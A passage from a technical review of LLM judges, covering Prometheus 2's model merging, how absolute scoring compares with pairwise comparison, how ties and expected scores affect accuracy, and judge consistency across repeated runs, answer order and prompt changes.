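| MT Bench Human Judgment | 65.49% | 70.78% | 68.73% | 71.96% |
| Auto-J Eval | 73.60% | 75.07% | 74.78% | 79.98% |

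Merging lowered the 7B model's accuracy on HHH Alignment by more than five points. The set has only 221 pairs, so the drop amounts to 12 pairs, and an accuracy near 75% at this size has a standard error of about three points. The other two sets are larger, with 3,360 and 1,392 pairs including ties, and the merged model was more accurate on both. The average weights all three sets equally, regardless of size.

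The larger model, Mixtral, gives better evidence that merging helps with pairwise comparison, because merging beat joint training on all three sets. But some of the gain seems to be recovered ability. On MT Bench Human Judgment, Mixtral's accuracy was 71.42% before any judge training. Training on comparisons alone reduced it to 66.27%, and merging raised it to 71.96%. On Auto-J Eval, however, the merged model scored more than four points higher than the model trained on comparisons alone and more than six points higher than the untrained model.

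Chance in both training and evaluation could affect these figures. The researchers list a single random seed for training, so the results do not show how much a judge would change if they trained it again. They averaged scoring results over three runs but evaluated comparison in only one, with random sampling and no error bars. A difference of 0.44 points under these conditions is no evidence that merging helps. The differences in scoring are much larger, but estimating them properly would still require repeated training runs.

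### Possible reasons for the gain

Kim and colleagues conclude that merging a scoring model with a comparing model helps because it combines the two formats, not because it averages two models whose errors partly cancel, as an ensemble does. To test this, they trained pairs of 7B judges on the same format with different random seeds and merged each pair. Merging two scoring models gave an average correlation of 0.517, below the 0.539 of a single scoring model. Merging two comparing models gave an accuracy of 72.21%, against 72.61% for a single comparing model. Merging a scoring model with a comparing model gave an average correlation of 0.624 and an accuracy of 73.50%.

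The control rules out averaging over random seeds as the explanation, at least for scoring. It doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the two same-format models learned from the same examples, while the mixed pair learned from two different datasets. More data in any format might have helped. Joint training also used both datasets and did worse at scoring, so more data can't be the whole explanation, but it could matter when the models are trained separately. Merging two scoring models trained on different scoring examples could test this.

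GPT-4-1106 provided the reference scores for this experiment and also wrote the feedback in the Preference Collection. A judge trained on that feedback may agree more with GPT-4-1106 because it has learned to assess responses the way that model does. Kim and colleagues report correlations with human scores for the finished Prometheus 2 models (0.544 and 0.555 on FLASK) but not for the specialists or the jointly trained judges, so it is unknown whether merging brought the scores closer to people's or only closer to GPT-4's.

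The researchers also varied α, the scoring model's share of the weight in a linear merge, and averaged results over their eight benchmarks, four for each format. Scoring was best with α at 0.5, and comparison was best at 0.3. They infer that both kinds of training contribute equally to scoring, and that comparison training helps scoring more than scoring training helps comparison.

The best value of α is weak evidence of how much each kind of training contributes. The comparing model was trained on twice as many examples, so its weights may have moved further from their starting values. If they did, weighting the two models equally would still give the comparing model more influence on the merged model.

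The gains in the main experiment are more direct evidence. For the 7B model, merging raised the scoring correlation by 16% over the specialist's but comparison accuracy by only 1%. For the larger model, the rises were 7% and 5%. However, guessing gives 50% accuracy in comparison, and if only accuracy above 50% is counted, the 5% rise becomes 15%. Whether comparison training was more helpful than scoring training in the larger model therefore depends on how the gains are measured.

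Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that merging works because scoring and comparing are similar enough for one set of weights to handle both without losing either skill, but different enough for separate training to work better than joint training. They acknowledge that they cannot explain the effect at a fundamental level. Their explanation is plausible, but without a measure of similarity between tasks it cannot be used to predict when merging will succeed. They suggest extending the method to other formats, which would show whether it works beyond this pair.

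### Two versions of the 7B judge

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how the researchers merged the 7B model. The main text names linear merging as the best method for Mistral-7B, and the list of training settings also gives linear merging, with α at 0.5. The appendix that compares merging methods names DARE-linear instead. The page for the released model states that it was merged but doesn't name the method.

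Two different models seem to appear under the name Prometheus 2 7B. The main scoring results match those of the linear merger on every benchmark that the comparison of methods also covers: 0.642 on Vicuna Bench, 0.543 on MT Bench, 0.544 with human scores on FLASK and 0.878 on Feedback Bench. The pairwise comparison results, including the 74.66% on HHH Alignment, match those of DARE-linear. The experiment comparing merging with joint training uses the DARE-linear figures for both formats.

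This would explain why the merged 7B model has a correlation of 0.645 with GPT-4 on FLASK in the main results and 0.659 in the training experiment. It would not explain why the untrained models' figures on FLASK also differ between the two tables (0.448 and 0.480 for Mistral, 0.483 and 0.507 for Mixtral), since those models involve no merging. Replacing 0.659 with 0.645 would lower the merged 7B model's scoring average from 0.624 to about 0.620, still far above the average for joint training.

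The difference between the two versions affects comparison more. With linear merging, accuracy on HHH Alignment is 78.73%, so most of the drop from the jointly trained judge's 80.09% disappears, but the gain on MT Bench Human Judgment also shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.8. Average accuracy over the three sets of human preferences ranges from 72.4% (slerp) to 74.2% (task arithmetic) across the six merging methods, compared with 73.1% for joint training. For a 7B judge, the choice of merging method thus affects comparison at least as much as the choice between merging and joint training.

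The evidence for the scoring advantage is stronger. The researchers report correlations with GPT-4 on Vicuna Bench and MT Bench for all six mergers and for the other training methods. The average correlation across the two benchmarks is 0.499 for joint training and 0.549 for the scoring specialist. All six mergers exceed the joint figure, though task arithmetic only narrowly, at 0.508. Linear merging, slerp and the two DARE methods also exceed the specialist by at least 0.04, while TIES is level with it.

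The way DARE-linear was chosen gives merging a further, smaller advantage. Kim and colleagues compared the six methods on the same benchmarks they used to report the final results, then picked the winner. The best of six attempts will look somewhat better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. Joint training had no comparable search. The researchers didn't repeat the search for Mixtral, citing limited computing resources, and used DARE-linear there because it had won on the smaller model. Selection should therefore account for less of the 8x7B judge's gains, although the main text describes DARE as the method that worked best for Mixtral, which implies at least some comparison.

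*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) used a safer procedure to build a model that scores answers to questions about images. The researchers also tried linear merging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, but chose the settings using 400 examples from a separate dataset. They then tested the merged models on a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and on picking the best of eight answers to a question.

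### Later merging of judges and reward models

No one seems to have independently repeated the experiment with two formats. The closest work is *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024), which introduced the multilingual scoring judge Hercule. The paper trained six judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each language, and merged them by linear averaging and by TIES. It compared the merged judges with a single judge trained on all six languages, using the same total GPU time for every approach.

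Merging generally beat joint training there too, so its advantage in scoring is not limited to Prometheus 2. The merged judge did about as well as the separate ones in languages with plenty of training text, such as German and French, but worse in languages with little. Merging avoided most of the loss in performance from combining languages, but unlike in Prometheus 2, it did not produce a judge clearly better than the separate ones. All six judges gave scores, so the experiment does not test how scoring and comparing interact.

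SFR-Judge and M-Prometheus both use joint training. Pombal and colleagues chose it for M-Prometheus for simplicity, so their choice is not evidence that merging works worse.

Other researchers have merged reward models, which usually score an answer without writing feedback. WARM, a 2024 method cited in *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025), averages the weights of several reward models trained for the same task. This resembles the same-format mergers that failed to help in Kim and colleagues' control, but WARM is meant to produce a reward that a model in training cannot easily exploit, which agreement with GPT-4 on fixed benchmarks does not measure. DogeRM, also from 2024, uses merging to give a reward model knowledge of a specialised domain. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) cites DogeRM and considers whether to use joint training or merging to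 combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in general assistants.

Judges can also be combined without changing their weights. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), each judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and a trained model decides how much each judge's probabilities count for each answer. This lets the system rely on different judges for different answers, whereas a merged model has one fixed set of weights. The disadvantage is that several judges must assess every answer. A poor judge can also make the combined scores worse. On the scale from 1 to 5, dropping one weak judge gave better results than combining them all.

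*JudgeMoE* trained its system on both scoring examples and comparisons. The system worked best when the comparisons supplemented the scores, with half the weight in the training objective. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that comparison data can improve scoring, although *JudgeMoE* used the data to train the system to combine judges rather than to judge responses itself.

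## Agreement with human judgments

Prometheus 2 works in both formats, so researchers can use the same judge to test which format agrees better with people. On BiGGen Bench, which has 2,840 human scores, Kim and colleagues found that the smaller Prometheus 2 model's scores had a correlation of 0.455 with the human scores, compared with 0.472 for the larger model and 0.599 for GPT-4. In direct comparisons, the same two Prometheus 2 models picked the answer people preferred in 74% and 79% of pairs. Correlation and accuracy are not directly comparable, so these figures do not show which format agrees better. A fairer test would be to compare the preferences implied by the judge's scores with its direct choices on the same set of pairs.

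### One judge, two formats

Kim and colleagues ran this test on three sets of human preferences. They included two general models, GPT-4-1106 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which received the same prompts as Prometheus 2 and so also wrote feedback before each verdict. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy of preferences derived from scores, then of direct comparison.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench Human Judgment | Auto-J Eval |
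|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 74.21 / 74.66 | 63.24 / 70.78 | 68.11 / 75.07 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 81.45 / 85.52 | 61.67 / 71.96 | 66.54 / 79.98 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 46.61 / 75.57 | 48.14 / 69.12 | 47.40 / 76.64 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 83.71 / 90.95 | 68.04 / 79.90 | 54.27 / 83.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.62 / 94.57 | 62.65 / 77.65 | 61.04 / 82.90 |

Pairwise comparison is more accurate than absolute scoring in all 15 cases. The smallest difference, for the 7B model on HHH Alignment, is one pair out of 221. Averaged over the three sets, pairwise comparison leads by 5 points for the 7B model, 9 for the 8x7B model, 16 for both GPT-4 and Claude, and 26 for Auto-J.

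Kim and colleagues interpret a small difference between the formats as a sign of robustness, but it can also mean that a judge is not very good at comparing. The 7B model and GPT-4 have almost the same average accuracy when scoring (68.5% and 68.7%), but GPT-4 is much more accurate when comparing (84.7%, versus 73.5% for the 7B model). GPT-4's wider gap between formats comes entirely from its better comparisons, so it is not a weakness.

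Some conditions of the test put absolute scoring at a disadvantage. None of the three sets includes reference answers, and Prometheus 2 learned to score with one. The rubrics are also general. HHH Alignment has four and the other two sets have one each, while Prometheus 2's training data had 1,000. The human labels come from comparing pairs of answers, and they might have been somewhat different if people had rated each answer separately.

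### How ties lower the accuracy of scores

The largest disadvantage is that Kim and colleagues count tied scores as errors. The test also leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties, so equal scores can never be correct.

Suppose that a judge scores two summaries of the same article and that people prefer the second. The judge assigns these probabilities to the possible scores:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Expected score |
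|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.40 |
| Second summary | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |

The judge prints a 4 for both summaries, although its expected scores slightly favour the one that people prefer. The same judgment earns nothing under Kim and colleagues' rule. It would earn half a point if ties counted as half, which is what a coin toss would earn on average, and it earns the full point if the expected scores are used.

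Ties could account for very large gaps. On Auto-J Eval, GPT-4 is right in 83.12% of direct comparisons but only 54.27% of score-derived preferences. Suppose that its scores were just as accurate as its comparisons whenever they differed. A tie rate t would then have to satisfy

(1 − t) × 83.12% = 54.27%

which gives t ≈ 35%. Kim and colleagues do not report the number of ties, so this is only an estimate of how many it would take.

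Another result fits this explanation. In a second version of the two larger tests, they kept the pairs that people called a tie. The judge declared a tie if its two scores were equal and otherwise compared the answers directly. GPT-4 then agreed with people in only 52.80% of cases on Auto-J Eval, slightly below the 53.88% for Mistral-7B without judge training. On MT Bench Human Judgment, GPT-4 led Mistral by more than six points. Its low result on Auto-J Eval is probably because it often gave equal scores there to answers that people could tell apart.

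Prometheus 2 may have fewer ties because its training data are balanced across the five scores. A general model can give most competent answers a 4 or a 5 without lowering its correlation with human scores much, but this makes it poor at choosing between two of them.

### Expected scores in place of printed ones

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost by using only the score a model prints. They tested the smaller Prometheus 2 model and three general models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of text answers. The first, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs, each with a preferred answer. The second is the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human judges agreed, which are probably easier than average. The models scored each answer from 1 to 9, and a tie earned half a point.

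The researchers compared a judge's most probable verdict, which is what it normally outputs, with the average of all possible verdicts weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered both formats, with and without written explanations. When the judges scored single answers in RewardBench without explanations, using the average raised accuracy by 4.0 points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Llama, 9.4 for Mistral and 9.2 for Prometheus 2.

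Most of the improvement from using expected scores came from pairs whose printed scores tied. On RewardBench, Llama's printed scores tied in 35% of pairs and GPT-4o's in 17%. In those tied pairs, the preferred answer had the higher expected score 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o. When the printed scores differed, they were about as accurate as the expected scores.

The treatment of ties can change the results substantially. Llama's printed scores had an accuracy of 72.2% with half a point for each tie. Under Kim and colleagues' stricter rule, which gives no credit for ties, their accuracy would be about 55%. Expected scores reached 79.3%. Llama's best accuracy in direct comparison was 74.2%, about 19 points above scoring under the strict rule but 5 points below scoring with expected scores. For GPT-4o, comparison is more accurate under every rule, but its lead shrinks from about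 15 points to 2.5.

Asking the models to print scores on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, still left many ties. Llama's tie rate fell only to 24%, and GPT-4o's rose to 20%, evidently because the models used only some of the 99 numbers. When the researchers instead rounded the expected score to the nearest whole number on the same scale, ties fell to 7% for Llama and 3% for GPT-4o. A developer who needs whole-number scores can therefore round the expected score and avoid most ties.

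Expected scores also partly reflect how strong a preference is. On MT-Bench, Wang, Zhang and Choi converted each judge's preference into a number between 0 and 1 and compared it with the average human verdict, this time including pairs on which people disagreed. For GPT-4o, the mean squared error was 0.145 with printed scores and 0.097 with expected scores. Lowering the expected score when the judge gives substantial probability to poor scores raised accuracy slightly further, to 79.9% for Llama on RewardBench.

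### Which judges compare better than they score

Once expected scores remove most of the ties, the better format depends on the judge. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unanimous MT-Bench pairs. "Explained" means the judge wrote a brief explanation before its verdict. The comparison figures also use probabilities, averaged over both orders of the two answers.

| Judge | Expected score, explained | Expected score, verdict only | Comparison, explained | Comparison, verdict only |
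|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 72.1 | 81.6 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

GPT-4o did better at comparison. The three smaller models each did best when scoring without an explanation, although Mistral's lead was only half a point and Llama's was 1.5. On RewardBench, the smaller models' advantage in scoring was larger, between 5 and 8 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to make use of a second answer in its prompt. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the advantage of comparison grew from the 7B model to the 8x7B model and again to GPT-4. Auto-J is an exception, with a larger gap than any of them despite having only 13 billion parameters.

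The results for Prometheus 2 warrant some caution because the test used a format it wasn't trained on, with a scale from 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 5. Its printed comparisons with explanations were right only 51.5% of the time, against 70.78% in Kim and colleagues' test on MT Bench Human Judgment. Wang, Zhang and Choi ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie, which pulls an inconsistent judge's accuracy towards 50%. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy to 75.4%. The 33.4% for comparison without an explanation is well below chance, and probably reflects an unfamiliar prompt more than a general weakness in comparing. Even so, the figures for explained verdicts agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that this judge compares somewhat better than it scores.

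The researchers also tested a hybrid format in which the judge reads both answers in one prompt and scores each one. Prometheus 2 reached 78.3% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 80.9% without one. Mistral reached 80.0% and 80.4%, well above its results in either standard format. Seeing both answers can apparently help a small judge even if it has trouble choosing the better one directly.

### Feedback before the score

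The three smaller models scored responses best when they wrote no explanation. This is awkward for judges such as Prometheus 2, which are designed to write feedback. On RewardBench, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the models' printed scores by only about 2 points, but it raised the accuracy of their expected scores by 6.6 to 10.6 points.

The reason is that an explanation narrows the range of scores that the judge still considers likely. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the score distribution averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale when the judge gave only a verdict, and about 0.3 points after an explanation. If x is the prompt with the answer and f is a piece of feedback, the probability of a score s across all the feedback that the judge might write is

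P(s | x) = Σ_f P(f | x) × P(s | x, f)

A judge that writes feedback once uses only one term of this sum. Suppose it is equally likely to criticise an unexplained word or overlook it. If it criticises the word, it gives a 3 with probability 0.95 and a 4 with probability 0.05, so the expected score is 3.05. If it overlooks the word, the probabilities are reversed and the expected score is 3.95. Averaging over both kinds of feedback gives 3.5, which reflects the judge's uncertainty. A score based on only one piece of feedback doesn't reflect that uncertainty and is close to a whole number, so it will often tie or nearly tie with another answer's score.

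Taking the expected score therefore helps little when a judge writes feedback first. Prometheus 2 gained only 0.3 points from it on RewardBench with an explanation and lost 0.4 on MT-Bench. One possible remedy is to sample several pieces of feedback and average the resulting scores. This approximates the full sum but multiplies the computation, and Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test it. Another is to read the score before the feedback, but the judge would then write feedback to fit a score it had already given, much as GPT-4 did when it wrote the comparative feedback for Prometheus 2's training data.

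The researchers tried only one prompt for explanations in each setting and trained none of the judges, so this evidence does not show that feedback generally makes scores worse. SFR-Judge, which learned to judge both with and without critiques, gave scores that agreed less with the reference scores when it skipped the critique. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, explanations generally helped the smaller models compare answers but made those models' expected scores less accurate. Whether feedback improves accuracy thus depends on the judge's training, the format and how a program reads the verdict. A developer can check by running the same judge with and without feedback.

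### Judges of images and video

More recent tests of both formats use models that judge images or video. In these tests, people rated each item separately, and the researchers derived human preferences from the ratings. Comparison usually agrees better with people here too, even though deriving preferences this way should favour scoring, if it favours either format.

In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash to predict how particular people would react to news posts, given a screenshot of the post and a profile of the person. The people had rated their own reactions from 1 to 7 for arousal (how activated they felt), dominance (how much in control they felt) and valence (how positive they felt). The table shows how often each model put two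 reactions in the same order as the human ratings, with half a point for ties. Each cell gives the percentage for direct scoring, then for comparison.

| Judge | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.32 / 70.09 | 70.61 / 74.60 | 75.51 / 77.09 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 68.49 / 70.58 | 69.61 / 73.82 | 76.49 / 76.53 |

Comparison helped both judges most on dominance, by about four points, and made almost no difference to Gemini on valence. The pattern was similar for reactions that people had rated only one point apart.

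The comparison results rest on 232,009 judgments, while direct scoring used one score for each of 4,926 reactions. Shi and colleagues compared each reaction with up to 60 others and turned the outcomes into ratings using Elo, a system from chess that updates two competitors' ratings after each contest. These ratings can also take many more values than scores on a seven-point scale, so they rarely tie. Repeated scores or expected scores might have narrowed a gap this small. The task also differs from ordinary judging, since the judges predicted a person's feelings rather than assessing the quality of an answer.

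In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested judges of generated video. Each video starts from a given image and should show what would plausibly happen next, such as an apple falling from a branch. Fifteen trained annotators rated videos from 11 generators on reasoning, consistency over time and appearance. The researchers combined the three ratings into one weighted score and derived about 6,000 preferences, counting scores less than 0.1 apart as a tie. The judges either compared two videos directly or rated each one on the same three qualities, and the researchers converted these ratings to preferences with the same weights and tie threshold.

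| Judge | Comparison (accuracy) | Scoring (accuracy) | Scoring (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.04% | 53.43% | 0.565 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 54.39% | 55.84% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 67.14% | 57.76% | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 67.74% | 57.85% | 0.626 |

Pairwise comparison was about ten points more accurate than absolute scoring for every judge except Gemini, which did slightly better with scoring. These accuracies include ties. Without ties, the larger Qwen model reached 73.05% with comparison, and Wu and colleagues report 67.63% for scoring by what appears to be the same judge. The gap shrinks from about 10 points to 5, so ties seem to explain roughly half of comparison's advantage in video as well.

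Wu and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is better for choosing between close candidates, while absolute scoring gives calibrated values for individual videos that can be used in training. Their evidence does not show that the scores are calibrated. In a calibrated judge, a score of 4 means the same as a 4 from a human, but they support the claim with rank correlation, which does not measure whether scores are too high or too low.

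Their results also suggest that comparison is less reliable when candidates are close. The comparing judge could choose either video or call a tie. It agreed with people in 89.1% of cases when the human scores of two videos differed by more than 1.5 points, but in only 47.5% when they differed by 0.5 or less. Errors on close pairs affected the ranking of the generators. People ranked Seedance 2.0 first and two versions of Sora 2 fifth and sixth, but ratings based on the judge's comparisons put the two Sora versions first and second. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge seeing only eight frames of each video. The Sora clips were longer, so their eight frames covered more events, which the judge often took as evidence of better reasoning. The judge also could not see the smoother motion that people valued in Seedance's videos.

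## Consistency across repeated runs, answer order and chains of comparisons

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same answers, so a reliable judge can still be wrong or badly biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that two judges in production use had both a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and severe position bias.

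Both absolute scores and pairwise comparisons can change from run to run. Scores can also change with small changes to the rubric. Comparisons can depend on the order of the answers, or form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Repeated runs

Kim and colleagues measured repeatability only for scoring. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha over three runs of each judge, where 1 means identical scores.

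| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no judge training | 0.516 | 0.439 | 0.588 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.602 | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | 0.546 | 0.623 | 0.698 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.638 | 0.686 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.836 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.828 | 0.860 | 0.898 |

The researchers conclude that judge training improves consistency only slightly and that starting with a larger model matters more. On average, training raised alpha by 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.08 for the 8x7B model. Moving from the 7B to the 8x7B model raised alpha by 0.11 without training and 0.13 with training. Model size did matter more, but training also accounts for a substantial part of the improvement.

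Alpha also depends on how widely a judge spreads its scores. If the observed disagreement is 0.2, alpha is 0.75 when the disagreement expected by chance is 0.8, but only 0.5 when it is 0.4. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 4, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so alpha can be low even if the scores rarely change.

For comparisons, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, prompted two general models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to judge 29 pairs of answers in ten categories. All the answers were good, which makes this a hard test. Each judge compared each pair 50 times and could declare a tie. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

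flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

If 43 of 50 runs favour the same answer, the flip rate is 14%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across both judges, but the judges' medians were 4% and 6%. Most pairs had steady verdicts, while 28% had flip rates above 20%.

Yagubyan infers that about one comparison in seven would change if the judge ran it again. The flip rate understates this risk, because either run could give the less common verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two single runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%.

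The same judges scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Yagubyan reports the intraclass correlation of these scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from consistent differences between answers instead of noise. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points.

These correlations cannot be compared with the flip rates. One is a ratio of variances, which is low partly because the answers were so similar in quality, and the other counts changed verdicts. A fair test would turn the two scores from each run into a preference and count how often the preference changed. The published figures allow a rough estimate. If one score has a standard deviation of 0.60, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.60 × √2, or about 0.85. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19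 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. With normally distributed noise, the probability that a single pair of scores reverses such a gap is

GPT-4o-mini: Φ(−0.19 / 0.85) ≈ 0.41

GPT-4.1-mini: Φ(−0.36 / 0.85) ≈ 0.34

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both figures are far above 13.6%, so for answers this close, a single comparison was probably steadier than a single pair of scores. The estimate is rough because real scores are whole numbers that often tie, and some questions produce more noise than others.

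Yagubyan concludes instead from the small gaps that comparison exaggerates differences that barely exist. The supporting test compared the scores of the two models' answers over all 29 questions and found no significant difference. But if each model gave the better answer to some of the questions, the gaps would cancel out, and the judges' choices could still reflect real differences.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes comparisons more consistent. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. Voting reduces random variation but not bias, because it converges on the judge's own usual verdict. It also doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed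 in 5 of 20 cases.

### Answer order

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the flips reflect both chance and position bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measures the two separately. Four small general models judged 100 pairs twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed 47 verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, 19 for Qwen3-4B, 30 for Qwen3-8B and 43 for Llama-3.1-8B.

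With the models' random sampling turned off, flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in OpenAI's computing systems, but position bias could also account for some of them if the answer order still varied between those runs.

The usual remedy for order effects is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs undecided. *Will the Judge Flip?* explores a method that needs less computation, using a simple classifier to predict from the judge's internal activations whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that does not, the classifier gave the flipping pair the higher risk score 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B (guessing would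 give 50%). If the classifier works well for the chosen judge, a developer could repeat only the risky pairs.

Position bias is worse on hard problems. Xu and colleagues found that judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning problems, than on three benchmarks that require less reasoning. On JudgeBench, the smaller Prometheus 2 model picked the right answer in both orders for 24.9% of pairs and the larger one for 38.6%. Guessing independently in each order would give 25%, so the smaller model did about as well as chance.

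Other developers had tried to train this bias away by including each pair in both orders. The model then learns from the two versions separately, and nothing in the training tells it that they are the same problem. Xu and colleagues linked the two versions when they trained their judge, J4R. They adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several outputs and learns to favour those that earn more than the group's average. Their procedure has three steps:

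1. The judge writes 16 critiques with verdicts for a pair in one order and 16 more for the same pair in the other order.
2. A program gives each output a reward R. Choosing the better answer earns 1 point and choosing the worse one earns 0. The program then adds 0.5 if the format is correct and subtracts 0.5 if it is not.
3. The program computes an advantage for each output, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability.

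The advantage is the sum of two terms:

(R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of the 16 in that order) / (standard deviation of those 16)

Suppose that every output has the correct format and that the judge chooses correctly in 14 of 16 outputs in the first order but only 6 of 16 in the second. A correct verdict then has an advantage of 0.775 + 0.378, or 1.15, in the first order and 0.775 + 1.291, or 2.07, in the second. Training therefore reinforces each correct verdict more strongly in the order where the judge usually errs.

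Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger, a 7B judge, and compared their method with simpler uses of GRPO. The table shows position-consistent accuracy. ReasoningJudgeBench is a larger set that the researchers built themselves.

| Version (%) | JudgeBench, accuracy | JudgeBench, consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 49.14 | 68.86 | 37.69 | 68.58 |
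| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.00 | 73.43 | 41.34 | 75.52 |
| GRPO, both orders, double training time | 51.71 | 77.71 | 42.01 | 77.95 |
| First term of the advantage only | 49.14 | 69.43 | 37.96 | 68.58 |
| J4R | 56.86 | 81.14 | 45.04 | 80.51 |

J4R leads in every column, but most of its improvement is in stability. Subtracting accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs that a judge got wrong in both orders. On JudgeBench, this share rose from 19.72% to 24.28%. When a judge contradicts itself, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is therefore its position-consistent accuracy plus half the share of inconsistent pairs:

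Starting judge: 49.14 + 31.14 / 2 = 64.71%

J4R: 56.86 + 18.86 / 2 = 66.29%

Ordinary accuracy thus rose by only 1.6 points, while position-consistent accuracy rose by 7.7. On ReasoningJudgeBench, ordinary accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. Training made the judge much more consistent but only slightly better at choosing the right answer in a single run. Many of its random errors became consistent ones, which judging in both orders cannot detect.

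### Changes to the scoring prompt

Answer order can't affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, but other parts of its prompt can still affect the score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this with five general models and a prompt adapted from Prometheus 2, so the judges wrote feedback before each score. They kept the answers the same but changed the order of the score descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer worth a score of 5. The table shows the percentage of scores on BiGGen Bench that differed from those given with the original prompt.

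| Judge | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Rubric in random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Reversing the rubric changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores and nearly half of Qwen3-8B's. Most of the changes were small. GPT-4o's scores changed by an average of 0.29 points over all answers, or about 1.2 points for each score that changed. Some of these changes may be noise. Li and colleagues turned off random sampling, but Yagubyan's results suggest that this does not make OpenAI's models fully repeatable, and the table does not show how much scores change when the original prompt is repeated.

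The changes to the rubric barely affected accuracy. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.615 with the original prompt and between 0.606 and 0.630 with the four changes to order or labels. The reference answer changed the most scores for GPT-4o but made them agree better with human scores, so a changed score is not necessarily worse. Reference answers with scores below 5 were riskier, because several judges then tended to give scores close to that of the reference.

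Adding even one example to the prompt can shift a judge's scores. Li and colleagues began their study after they added an example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers changed. If such a shift raises every score equally, the ranking stays the same, whereas a flipped comparison always reverses a preference. The risk is greatest when developers compare scores from different prompts, for example before and after updating the rubric.

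### Cycles

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without any randomness. Suppose that it compares explanations on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and chooses the one that is better on at least two of the three:

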